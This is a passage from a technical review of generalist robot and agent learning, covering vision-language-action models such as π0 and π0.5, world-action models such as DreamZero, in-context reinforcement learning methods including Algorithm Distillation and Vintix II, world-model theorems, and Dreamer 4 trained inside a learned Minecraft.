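| One bin per number (RT-2) | 1/256 of each value's range | 1–3 actions per second at 55 billion parameters | Needs no new layers, but failed on the 20 Hz and 50 Hz tasks above |
| FAST | Small, adjustable rounding error | About 750 ms per second of movement | Trains quickly; one tokeniser can serve many robots |
| Flow matching (π0) | Continuous values | About 100 ms per second of movement | Needs an action expert trained from random weights, and more computing time |

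Newer tokenisers are designed to reduce the delay or encode actions better. *FASTer* (2025) learns its compression from data and predicts tokens in blocks instead of one at a time. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its tokeniser to keep the physical order of actions, so that neighbouring codes stand for similar movements.

### Fitting different joints into one model

The simplest way to share a model between robots is to pad their action vectors to the same length. Black and colleagues gave every robot in π0 a vector of 18 numbers, enough for two six-joint arms, two grippers, a moving base and an adjustable torso. A single UR5e arm needs only seven, so the other 11 are zeros. If a robot has fewer than three cameras, the model ignores the empty image slots. The network still has to learn what each number means for each robot, because the seventh could control the gripper on a six-joint arm and a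 joint on a seven-joint arm.

Separate input and output layers, like those in Polubarov and colleagues' network, avoid this ambiguity, but a robot with a new format needs new layers. The end-effector format of Open X-Embodiment needs no padding or new layers for a different arm, but its seven numbers do not cover a second arm or a moving base.

A shared tokeniser can also help. Pertsch and colleagues trained one, FAST+, on a million one-second chunks of movement from single-arm, two-arm and mobile robots. It at least halved the number of tokens on datasets from robot setups it had not been trained on. This shows that it can compress a new robot's movements, but doesn't show that a policy can control the robot. Pertsch and colleagues tested policies only on stationary arms.

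π0 was trained on seven robot configurations and 68 broadly defined tasks, along with public datasets. To prevent the most common tasks from dominating, Black and colleagues weighted each combination of robot and task by n^0.43, where n is its number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data therefore gets only about seven times the weight. Without fine-tuning, π0 was almost perfect at folding shirts and at the easier table-clearing tasks.

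Older models benefited less from pooling data from many robots. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA that represents actions as bins and predicts one action at a time, did better on the UR5e's tasks when trained on that arm alone than when trained on every robot. When Black and colleagues fine-tuned models on new tasks, small networks trained from scratch on the task came closer to π0's performance than the older pretrained models did.

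Pretraining made π0 more sample-efficient. π0 sometimes scored twice as high as the same architecture without robot pretraining, and the gains were larger on tasks that resembled the pretraining data. On a task that involved putting a plastic container in a microwave, π0 clearly beat the other methods with one hour of demonstrations, but with five hours it only matched them. Pretraining seems to matter most when demonstrations are scarce, as O'Neill and colleagues had found with small datasets.

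### π0.5 in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested robots on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Each robot has two six-joint arms on a wheeled base, and the model sends it 18 or 19 numbers 50 times per second. The training data included only about 400 hours from such mobile robots, recorded in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including stationary arms in homes, various robots in laboratories, and web images with captions or questions.

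π0.5 uses both FAST and flow matching. In the first phase, which lasts 280,000 steps, the model learns to predict FAST tokens, because they train quickly. The second phase adds a flow-matching action expert and lasts another 80,000 steps. The finished model uses the action expert to control the robot, because it is faster.

The same network also chooses the next subtask. If g is the overall task, u the subtask, o the observation and a the chunk of actions, the policy is

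π(a, u | o, g) = π(u | o, g) × π(a | o, u)

For example, the model might receive the task "put away the dishes", output "pick up the plate" and then produce the movements for that subtask. The movements depend on the subtask and not directly on the overall task, so data from a stationary arm can help with picking up plates, while web data and spoken instructions from human supervisors help with deciding what to do next.

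The robots worked in three real homes, where they put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and objects in a drawer. Each task took about two to five minutes. Black and colleagues report consistent success in each home, measured by the share of steps completed. They also showed the robots cleaning for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. The robots still made mistakes, such as failing to open drawers with unfamiliar handles or repeatedly opening and closing the same drawer while putting things away.

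To measure the effect of diversity, Black and colleagues varied the number of places in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of training samples the same. Average performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of places, and with 104 it matched that of a model trained in the test homes. A model trained in the test homes but without the data from other robots and the web did much worse, so for these tasks broad training was more useful than prior experience of the rooms.

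The researchers also trained versions of π0.5 without some of the data sources. Leaving out data from the stationary arms or the laboratory robots significantly lowered performance, and leaving out both lowered it further. Web data made no significant difference to the household tasks, but it helped when the robot had to pick up an unfamiliar kind of object. The results for the robot data are good evidence that recordings of one body can improve the control of another. But the mobile robots in the test were of the same types as in training, so π0.5 generalised to new homes but not to new bodies.

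### Predicting video and actions together

VLAs start from models trained on text and still images. This helps a robot recognise a shoelace, but a still image does not show how to untie one. Another approach starts from a model that generates video. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches as standing out in research on robot foundation models: VLAs, and world-action models, which predict future observations together with actions.

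The world-action model DreamZero comes from Fan's group at Nvidia. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built it from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It predicts the next 1.6 seconds of video, o′, and the actions for the same period, a:

π(o′, a | o, g) = π(o′ | o, g) × π(a | o, o′)

Here o includes past images and the robot's current joint positions, and g is the instruction. The first factor predicts what the scene will look like as the robot carries out the task. The second is an inverse dynamics model that uses these predicted images instead of the real next state. A single network learns both factors with flow matching, starting from noisy video and noisy actions. More generally, Zhu describes policies, forward models and inverse models as conditional distributions of one joint distribution over actions and future observations.

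After each chunk of actions, the program replaces the predicted images in the model's memory with real camera images, so errors in the predicted video don't build up from one chunk to the next.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, doing varied work. They compared it with two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, which they trained further on the same recordings. In unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, DreamZero averaged 62.2% of the possible progress on tasks from its training data, while the better VLA averaged 27.4%. On ten tasks absent from that data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% and the better VLA 16.3%. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction.

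These scores count partial progress. In a separate test on a Franka arm, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed only 22.5% of its attempts. The two VLAs completed 12.5% and 7.5%. The comparison doesn't show whether DreamZero's advantage comes from predicting video during robot training or from starting with a model already trained on video.

Varied data also helped DreamZero. When Ye and colleagues replaced the varied recordings with 500 hours of 70 tasks, each repeated many times, progress on simple picking and placing fell from 50% to 33%. A smaller DreamZero with 5 billion parameters reached only 21% on the varied data. The comparison between datasets and π0.5's result both suggest that varied data helps even when the amount is fixed. They don't yet give a rule for predicting success from the number of places, tasks or hours, and Ye and colleagues say that evidence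 for such scaling laws is still lacking.

### Moving to another body

DreamZero can also learn from videos without recorded motor commands. Ye and colleagues recorded 20 minutes of a different two-armed robot, the YAM, performing nine of the tasks absent from DreamZero's training. They used these recordings only to train the video prediction, and mixed them with the original AgiBot data to preserve the link between video and actions. The AgiBot's average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the YAM videos, and to 54.3% with 12 minutes of video of people performing the tasks.

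These results are promising because video of people is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations. But the standard errors were about 8 to 10 percentage points, and the videos showed the same tasks as the test. The improved models also received 10,000 extra training steps, and Ye and colleagues did not report a control that had the extra training but not the new videos.

Ye and colleagues then adapted the AgiBot model to control the YAM, using 55 trajectories, or about 30 minutes of data, from 11 tasks. The adapted model followed instructions to pick up objects absent from that data, including pumpkins and teddy bears. Both robots have two arms with similar grippers, which probably made the transfer easier. A robot with fingers or legs would be a harder test. DreamZero is not yet one policy for many bodies, because Ye and colleagues pretrained separate versions for the AgiBot and the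 Franka.

Predicting video takes a lot of computation. At first, DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds on one graphics processor to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions per second, on two Nvidia GB200 processors. Current VLAs can run more than 20 times per second on consumer hardware. DreamZero's fastest version made 74% progress on clearing a table, compared with 83% for a version that took 0.35 seconds. DreamZero also has only about six seconds of visual memory, and it performs poorly on tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key.

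### What robots now share

Many robots can now use written instructions and camera images as common inputs. They can also share an action tokeniser, a padded output vector and most of a network's weights. π0 and π0.5 use one set of weights for robots with one arm, two arms or a moving base. This comes close to the unified policy interface that Liu and colleagues described, at least for robots that handle objects with grippers. So far, these models have improved generalisation and sample efficiency but not credit assignment, because they, like Gato, learn mainly by imitation.

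The meaning of the output still depends on the robot. π0.5 scales each dataset's actions separately, and its prompt specifies whether the numbers are targets for the joints or for the end effector. A conventional controller on the robot then moves the motors toward those targets. DreamZero has a separate encoder and decoder for actions. It takes 32 action numbers per time step, according to *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026). *Action Images* (2026) tries to remove the separate encoder and decoder by drawing each action as images from several viewpoints, so that a video model can output actions in the format it already uses. Its images represent the seven action numbers of a single arm and gripper.

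Robots also still need training data recorded on their own bodies. The 30 minutes of YAM data were enough for picking up and placing objects with a body much like the AgiBot's. Black and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on about five hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex.

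## 2025–2026: learning a new task from interaction alone

In-context reinforcement learning is meant to let an agent learn a new task without the demonstrations or fine-tuning that models like π0 rely on. The agent attempts the task, reads the record of its own actions and rewards, and chooses better actions as the record grows, while its weights stay fixed. This is the most direct attempt to improve sample efficiency, because an agent that did it well would need only a few attempts at each new task. Researchers proposed the two main methods in 2022 and 2023, tested them on small problems, and scaled them up in 2025 and 2026.

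### Algorithm Distillation

Gato and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer can't get better at a task by practising it. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to their training data. Gato's experts had finished learning before they were recorded. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's Atari recordings follow DQN agents from beginner to expert, but the model's four-frame window is far too short to show any progress.

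Their method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a network on whole learning histories:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on each of many tasks, starting from scratch every time. Save everything it does, from the first clumsy episode to the last.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it, by minimising the sum of −log π(a(t) | h(t−1), o(t)) over all tasks and steps. Here o(t) is the current observation, and h(t−1) holds the earlier observations, actions and rewards, including those from previous episodes.
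3. On a new task, start with an empty history and let the network act. Add each step to the history, and drop the oldest steps once the window is full.

The loss is the same as in behavioural cloning, and only the data differ. At any point in a history, the recorded agent plays slightly better than it did a few episodes earlier, so the network has to learn how rewards change the agent's play to predict its next action well.

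One test used a 9 by 9 grid with an invisible key and an invisible door. The agent saw only its own coordinates, and earned one reward for finding the key and another for then reaching the door. The key and the door can each be in any of the 81 cells, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 tasks. Laskin and colleagues trained a network on fewer than 2,000 of them, and it came close to the best possible score on tasks that were mostly unseen. They also trained the same network, with the same context window, on expert play alone. This version improved little or not at all with practice, because its training data showed experts walking straight to the goal and never searching for it.

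The method needs a long window and many tasks. Learning began to appear when the window held about one episode, but near-optimal results required two to four episodes. Networks trained on 18 or fewer key-and-door tasks learned nothing on new ones, those trained on 37 to 151 learned a little, and the best were trained on more than 1,200.

The network can also learn faster than the algorithm it imitates. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each history, the recorded agent seemed to improve about ten times as fast, and the network learned to improve at a similar pace. The original algorithm still reached a slightly higher final score.

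### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the best action rather than imitate the steps another agent took to find it. Each training example has a set D of past transitions from one task, a query state s, and the best action a* in that state. A transition records a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Training minimises −log π(a* | s, D). The transitions can come in any order, since each gives the same information about the task wherever it appears.

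This simple objective produces an agent that explores. Suppose a game has three levers. One pays out with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.2, and each lever is equally likely to be the good one. The training data contain random pulls from many such games, and the label for each game is its good lever. The table follows 900 games in which the first two pulls happened to be A and then B:

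| Good lever | Games | A pays nothing | A pays nothing, then B pays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 60 | 12 |
| B | 300 | 240 | 192 |
| C | 300 | 240 | 48 |

If the only observation so far is that A paid nothing, the correct label is A in 60 of 540 games, B in 240 and C in 240. The loss is smallest when the network's output matches these shares of 11%, 44% and 44%. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities that each lever is the good one. An agent that samples its next pull from the network's output therefore chooses each lever with the probability that the lever is best, which is Thompson sampling. If it pulls B and gets a payout, the shares become 5%, 76% and 19%, so it will usually pull B again but sometimes try C. It stops experimenting as evidence accumulates.

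Posterior sampling extends Thompson sampling to tasks with many steps. According to *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), the trained network implicitly computes the probability of each task given D, samples a task from that distribution, and follows the best policy for it.

Lee, Xie and colleagues prove that the network behaves identically to posterior sampling if it fits its training data perfectly and the recorded actions don't depend on hidden knowledge of the task. If an expert who knew the good lever had made the pulls, the choice of lever would itself be evidence, and the table would no longer be correct. In tasks with many steps, the network must also receive as input the actions it has already chosen in the current episode. Otherwise it could head for one possible goal on one step and a different one on the next. They left out this last condition in their experiments, so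 the method only approximates posterior sampling there.

The proof leads to a bound on regret, the reward an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. Over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the expected regret is at most of the order of

C H^(3/2) S √(AK)

apart from logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as many episodes halve it. C is the largest ratio between how often a task comes up in use and how often it came up in pretraining. If pretraining could never have produced the new task, no finite C exists and the bound guarantees nothing.

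In games with five levers, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer did as well as Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm that gives a bonus to levers it has rarely tried. Lee, Xie and colleagues also tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with one invisible goal, using 20 goal positions held out of training. After reading recordings of random walks, which had earned 1.1 points on average, it earned 61.5. Algorithm Distillation did worse with such recordings because it learns to do somewhat better than the play it reads, rather than to find the best policy at once. In another test, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer read expert routes for two tasks and combined them into a route for a third, which return conditioning can't do in general.

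Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, show that Algorithm Distillation also infers the task. With M for the task and h for the history, its ideal policy is

π(a | h) = Σ P(M | h) P(a | h, M)

where the sum runs over all tasks and the last factor is what the source algorithm would do on task M after that history. In the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, the best policy for M takes its place. It can therefore skip the source algorithm's slow search, but someone has to supply the best actions during pretraining. For problems more complex than levers, this usually means training an agent on each task first. Lee, Xie and colleagues tried this with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and lost little performance.

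### Adaptation through large-scale reinforcement learning

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to reward an agent for adapting. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which was trained this way in XLand 2.0, a generator of varied three-dimensional worlds and games, some with other players. Each task can last for several trials. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not, so the agent can use what it discovers in the first trial to earn rewards in the next. AdA had to interact with its worlds throughout training, whereas Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learn from recordings.

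### From Vintix to Vintix II

*Vintix* (2025) scaled Algorithm Distillation to several domains at once. It did well on its training tasks but had limited success on new ones. For *Vintix II*, released in April 2026, Polubarov and colleagues switched to the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and more than tripled the data, to 710 million transitions from 209 tasks. The tasks span ten domains, including robot arms and hands, simulated walking robots, driving, physics puzzles, industrial machinery and energy use in buildings.

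Each task's recordings came from a demonstrator, usually a trained agent. Polubarov and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to the demonstrator's actions, so the recordings range from poor to expert play. They labelled each observation with the action the demonstrator would have taken. The network reads up to 4,096 shuffled transitions and generates its action by flow matching, as π0 does, so it can sample one of several distinct actions when the transitions leave the task ambiguous.

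Vintix II can start a held-out task with demonstrations in its context or with nothing. The table counts the held-out tasks on which it reached about 80% of the demonstrator's score or more, where 0% is random play:

| Domain | How the held-out tasks differ from training | With 2,500 steps of demonstration | Without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and cooling | Mixed weather instead of hot or cool | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
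| Energy use in homes | The last two months of the year | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Driving | Different road layouts | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Industrial machinery | Higher values of one setting | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Control theory | Another aircraft, cable and physical equation | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | Five other tasks, such as locking a door | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Physics puzzles | Six other puzzles | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
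| Two robot hands | Five other tasks, such as opening a door | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Humanoid | Three other movements | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Overall, Vintix II reached this level on 29 of the 46 tasks with demonstrations and on 23 without. The kind of change mattered much more than the demonstrations. On the 24 tasks in the first four rows, which change the weather, month, road or setting, it succeeded on 22 with demonstrations and 20 without. On the 19 tasks in the last four rows, which require a different skill, it succeeded on four with demonstrations and one without. In a separate test on the walking robots and other simulated bodies from training, it usually handled small changes in gravity and viscosity.

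Polubarov and colleagues report that Vintix II did about as well without demonstrations as with them in eight of the ten domains, including the physics puzzles and the humanoid, where it did badly either way. In the domains where it did well, some of the new tasks may have been so similar to the training tasks that it had little to learn. From the first episode, it played almost as well as the demonstrator on several sets of training tasks. Plots of its score by episode could show whether it was learning or only generalising from its training, but they cover only the training tasks.

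Exploration is a weakness of Vintix II. On five of the 45 Meta-World training tasks, such as inserting a peg from the side, it scored zero without demonstrations and matched the demonstrator with them. It had learned the skills, but rewards alone did not lead it to use them. On other training tasks, it discovered both the task and the goal position without demonstrations, including on basketball, which JAT never learned. Polubarov and colleagues cite researchers who consider it unrealistic to expect adaptation to the five held-out Meta-World tasks without extra information.

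The training data may contribute to the problem. The proof for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer assumes that the recorded actions don't depend on hidden knowledge of the task, but Vintix II's recordings come from demonstrators that already knew the task. The network could therefore mistake its own early guesses for a demonstrator's informed actions, which is the delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

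### What demonstrations add

*REGENT* (2024) starts with a program that finds the demonstration state most similar to the current one and repeats the action taken there. In unfamiliar environments, this lookup alone matched or beat the leading generalist agents of the time. REGENT combines it with a transformer that learns to use the retrieved examples. The combined system outperformed other generalist agents in new environments, even after those agents had been fine-tuned on demonstrations, and it used about a tenth as much pretraining data. It still had difficulty with new bodies and long tasks.

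On the five held-out Meta-World tasks, with about 25 demonstrations each, Vintix II scored 8.2% higher than REGENT and 63% higher than the first Vintix. On new goal positions for the 45 training tasks, Vintix II reached 85% of the demonstrator's score without demonstrations, 3% more than REGENT reached with 100 demonstrations per task. The small leads over REGENT are hard to interpret because Polubarov and colleagues took REGENT's scores from its original paper, which measured them against demonstrators that were weaker in some cases and handled goal positions differently.

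The success of a lookup program also suggests caution about any test with demonstrations, because an agent can score well by copying them without learning from rewards. Vintix II's output does become more certain with more demonstrations, as posterior sampling predicts, but a good imitator's output would too.

### New formats and too little data

Vintix II uses separate encoders and decoders for each group of tasks, which caused a problem in its test. One held-out task, passing an object between two robot hands, had a combination of observations and actions that no training task shared. The network could not process it, so Polubarov and colleagues recorded a score of zero. An entirely new domain would cause the same problem, so in-context learning has not removed the need for a unified representation.

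Vintix II also has little training data for its size, with 710 million transitions for 928 million parameters, or less than one transition per parameter. Studies of language models have found that about 20 tokens per parameter is the most efficient ratio. If the same ratio applied to transitions, which nobody has established, Vintix II would need 18.6 billion of them, or 26 times its present data. More recordings of the same 209 tasks might help less than a wider range of tasks.

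### A memory that does not grow

In-context learning stops when the useful part of the history no longer fits in the context window. Vintix II's window of 4,096 transitions holds 40 episodes of a Meta-World task, but only four of a walking task with 1,000 steps per episode. Vintix II splits year-long building simulations into months so that several episodes fit. A longer window requires much more computation, which grows with the square of the sequence length in a standard transformer.

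In September 2026, Ma and colleagues addressed this with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation. Their agent has a working memory of recent steps and a long-term memory with a fixed number of learned vectors:

1. The policy network chooses each action from both memories and the current observation.
2. When the working memory is full, a second transformer compresses its contents, together with the old long-term memory, into a set of candidate vectors c.
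3. The program updates the long-term memory z with z ← (1 − g)z + g(c + δ). A small network sets g, between 0 and 1, for each number in the memory, and a correction δ. Where g is near 0, the old memory stays almost unchanged.
4. The program keeps the last few steps in the working memory, deletes the rest, and continues.

The compressor first learns to produce vectors from which another network can reconstruct the history. It then trains together with the policy on the Algorithm Distillation loss, which pushes it to keep information that helps predict the next action. For a 9 by 9 grid with one invisible goal, the working memory holds 25 steps and the long-term memory holds 15 vectors.

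Ma and colleagues tested the memory with a lever game in which the agent makes 50 pulls, goes through meaningless steps without reward, and then makes 50 more pulls. Ordinary Algorithm Distillation with a short window lost the first half and had to explore again. With a window long enough for the whole game, it retained the information across the 50 meaningless steps used in training but performed much worse when there were 100 or 200. The recurrent version matched UCB at both longer delays, although it had never trained on them.

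It also beat ordinary Algorithm Distillation on both grid games and generally matched or beat it on Meta-World tasks, at a lower cost per action:

| Test | Window, ordinary version (tokens) | Window, recurrent version (tokens) | Computation per action, compared with ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with one goal | 240 | 90 | 19% |
| Grid with key and door | 300 | 216 | 42% |
| Meta-World | 1,200 | 300 | 7% |

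On the key-and-door game, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer scored higher than either version. Ma and colleagues point out that it needs the best actions for training, while Algorithm Distillation needs only the histories. But those histories also limit what their agent can learn, and the source algorithm had played this game far from optimally.

The saving in use comes with harder training, because the network has to learn through a chain of memory updates. This makes training less stable, and on the lever game the network converged more slowly than either ordinary version. The networks are also tiny, and each handles a single kind of task. It is not yet known whether a fixed memory would be enough for an agent like Vintix II, which has to tell ten domains apart.

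### Counting the whole cost

In-context agents look very sample-efficient if one counts only the interaction on the new task. The pretraining used interaction too, and the saving on later tasks has to repay it. The number of new tasks needed to break even is

N = (interaction used in pretraining) / (interaction to learn one task from scratch − interaction to learn it in context)

In one of their key-and-door experiments, Laskin and colleagues ran the source algorithm on 2,048 tasks for 2,000 episodes of 50 steps, or 205 million steps. If a new task takes 2,000 episodes to learn from scratch and 300 in context, the length of some of their tests, then learning in context saves 85,000 steps per task. At that rate, it would take about 2,400 new tasks to save as many steps as pretraining used. The game has 4,513 tasks left, so pretraining would reduce the total number of steps for someone who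 wanted to solve most of them. Even if learning in context took no steps, making up for pretraining would take 2,048 new tasks, because each pretraining task used as many steps as learning a new one from scratch.

To produce their training data, Lee, Xie and colleagues ran PPO for 1,000 episodes on each of 80 goals, or 80,000 episodes in total. If a new goal takes 40 episodes in context instead of 1,000, the 20 held-out goals need 19,200 fewer episodes. The experiment therefore used about four times as many episodes as it could have saved.

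The 710 million transitions recorded for Vintix II are only a small part of the interaction required, because most of the demonstrators had to learn first. Three general agents for the physics puzzles trained for a total of 6 billion steps, before further training on individual puzzles. The humanoid demonstrators trained for 30 million steps per task, and some robot-hand demonstrators were still unreliable after 1.5 billion. These training runs and the recordings alone total more than 8 billion steps.

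Vintix II failed in the domains where it could have saved the most training. It learned none of the three new humanoid movements, each of which can take an ordinary agent up to 30 million steps. It mastered the new industrial settings, but an ordinary agent needs only a million steps for those. At a million steps saved per task, Vintix II would have to solve more than 8,000 new tasks to offset its pretraining. It also did well in home energy and control theory, but the demonstrators in those domains were conventional optimisation and control methods that needed no reinforcement learning.

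Counting only the demonstration steps an agent reads can understate the work needed to learn a new task. The 2,500 steps that Vintix II read for each new task came from a demonstrator for that same task, which in most domains had first had to learn it. A person could sometimes provide such demonstrations with less effort, though probably not for a power system or a robot hand with dozens of motors.

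These sums count simulated and real steps equally, although real steps can take far longer. In the home-energy simulator, one step represents an hour. Half a million steps, about what the heating and cooling demonstrators needed, would take 57 years in a real home, but a simulator can run them quickly. If an agent can practise in simulation and then adapt to a real building within a few weeks, billions of simulated steps may be justified. All the experiments with Vintix II and both versions of Algorithm Distillation took place in simulation, so they don't show whether the adaptation would work on a real system.

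## 2025–2026: world models and training in generated worlds

The in-context agents of 2025 and 2026 relied on billions of steps in hand-programmed simulators. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment responds to actions, and an accurate one could replace such a simulator. Trajectory Transformer included a simple world model in 2021, whereas Gato and π0 learned mainly to choose actions. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proved that an agent can't become reliably general without learning how its environment works, even if it isn't trained to predict. Other researchers at the company trained an agent inside a learned version of Minecraft.

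### What an agent's choices say about its environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal instead of a reward. Two numbers describe its ability:

- Goal depth, n. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", which has depth 2. It can also offer a choice between sequences. The agent can handle goals of up to n sub-goals.
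- Failure rate, δ. For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give this agent goals and see which actions it chooses can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then for n greater than 1

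|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 when δ = 0 and 0.10 when δ = 0.5. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could on long goals must therefore still encode a fairly accurate model. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P = 0.01, with n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.014, which exceeds P itself, so the agent may not know whether the event can happen at all.

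The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent has to press it ten times, returning to the button after each press. With its first action, the agent has to commit to which outcome will count as success, the door opening at most r times or more than r times.

1. Start with r = 0. The door stays shut all ten times with probability 0.03, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 0".
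2. Raise r by one and ask again. At r = 2, "at most 2" has a probability of 0.38, so the agent still chooses "more than 2".
3. At r = 3, "at most 3" has a probability of 0.65, and the agent switches.
4. Divide the value of r at the switch by the number of presses. The estimate is 3/10, or 0.3.

Each press adds two sub-goals (the press and its outcome) and the first action adds one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 presses. An imperfect agent may choose the less likely of two options when their probabilities are close. The point where it switches therefore gives only a range for the probability, so the error grows with δ.

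Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random trajectories of different lengths, and those trained on longer trajectories could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. But the average error in the recovered probabilities was still low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the average failure rate stayed within 4%. This is encouraging because no real agent is reliable on every goal.

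The result doesn't hold for agents with only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their first action. To open a door in one step, an agent needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices give no useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

An agent like Gato, which never learned to predict observations, would therefore have to encode its environment's dynamics in its policy to become reliable at long tasks. This supports including dynamics in the unified representation that Liu and colleagues proposed. Richens and colleagues add that an agent needs more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in the same one. It must know which parts of the environment affect which others, and the transition probabilities alone don't always determine this.

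### Random policies and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. At 1/2, an agent could flip a coin for every either-or goal, because succeeding half the time is always at least half the best achievable rate, and nobody could learn anything about the door from its choices. Below 1/2, the agent has to favour the more likely option whenever the gap between the two options is large enough. The guarantee is looser than for a predictable agent. With P = 0.5, 50 presses and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.11 instead of 0.07.

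Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The original goals combine many sequences. For example, a door can open exactly three times in ten presses in 120 different orders. Each simpler goal offers only two sequences, such as "the door opens on the next press" or "the door stays shut for the next s presses". If the door opens with probability 0.3, a perfect agent prefers to bet on it staying shut for three presses (probability 0.34) over it opening on the next press, but prefers the opening over it staying shut for four presses (0.24). These two choices place the probability between 0.28 and 0.32.

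The theorem also holds when the agent sees the state only partly, or even when all states look the same. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and attributes it to the goals, which refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will therefore eventually press the button often enough. It only has to know at the start which outcome is more likely, and it can achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which all states look alike would not need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking longer might also make the theorem false. A robot looking for a cup has to recognise the cup and find it in reasonable time, so the result for partial observation has little bearing on robots.

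Neither paper shows that an agent uses such a model to plan. The information is present in the agent's choices, but the agent may be unable to use it for anything else. The theorems also don't cover environments in which the agent isn't competent, so a robot that is reliable in kitchens may know nothing about power grids. They assume the agent can already achieve long goals and don't explain how it could acquire that ability.

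### Practising inside a learned Minecraft

One way to acquire it is to train a world model first and let the agent practise inside it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did this for Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4, which has 2 billion parameters. Training has three phases:

1. Learn to predict the game. One network compresses each video frame into a small set of numbers. A transformer then learns to predict the numbers for the next frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions, using a fast form of flow matching.
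2. Learn to imitate. The transformer receives a task as an extra input and learns to predict the recorded player's actions and rewards.
3. Practise in the predicted game. The program takes a moment from the recordings, the policy chooses actions, and the world model generates what happens next. The reward predictor scores the result. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely if they led to a better return than expected, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the one from phase 2.

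Dreamer 4's policy never acts in the real game during training. All its data come from 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors, recorded as video with the matching mouse and keyboard actions. The aim was to mine a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had found a diamond without practising in the game. A VLA trained on the same recordings, starting from the pretrained model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

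Learning to predict the game helped even before the practice phase. Behavioural cloning worked better when it started from the world model than from Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 had been pretrained with far more data and computation. Practice then raised the success rate further, especially for the hardest items to get, and made the agent faster.

Dividing the game into 20 tasks, each with its own reward, made credit assignment easier. During the test, Dreamer 4 received its tasks in order from a fixed list, so it didn't have to discover that it needed an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond.

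Dreamer 4 got much further than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that also learned only from recordings, with about a hundredth of the data. But it didn't need less data than its own predecessor, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which learned without human recordings and found diamonds within 100 million steps of real play. Dreamer 4's recordings contain about 183 million frames. The advantage, as with imitation learning, is that all of them existed before training began.

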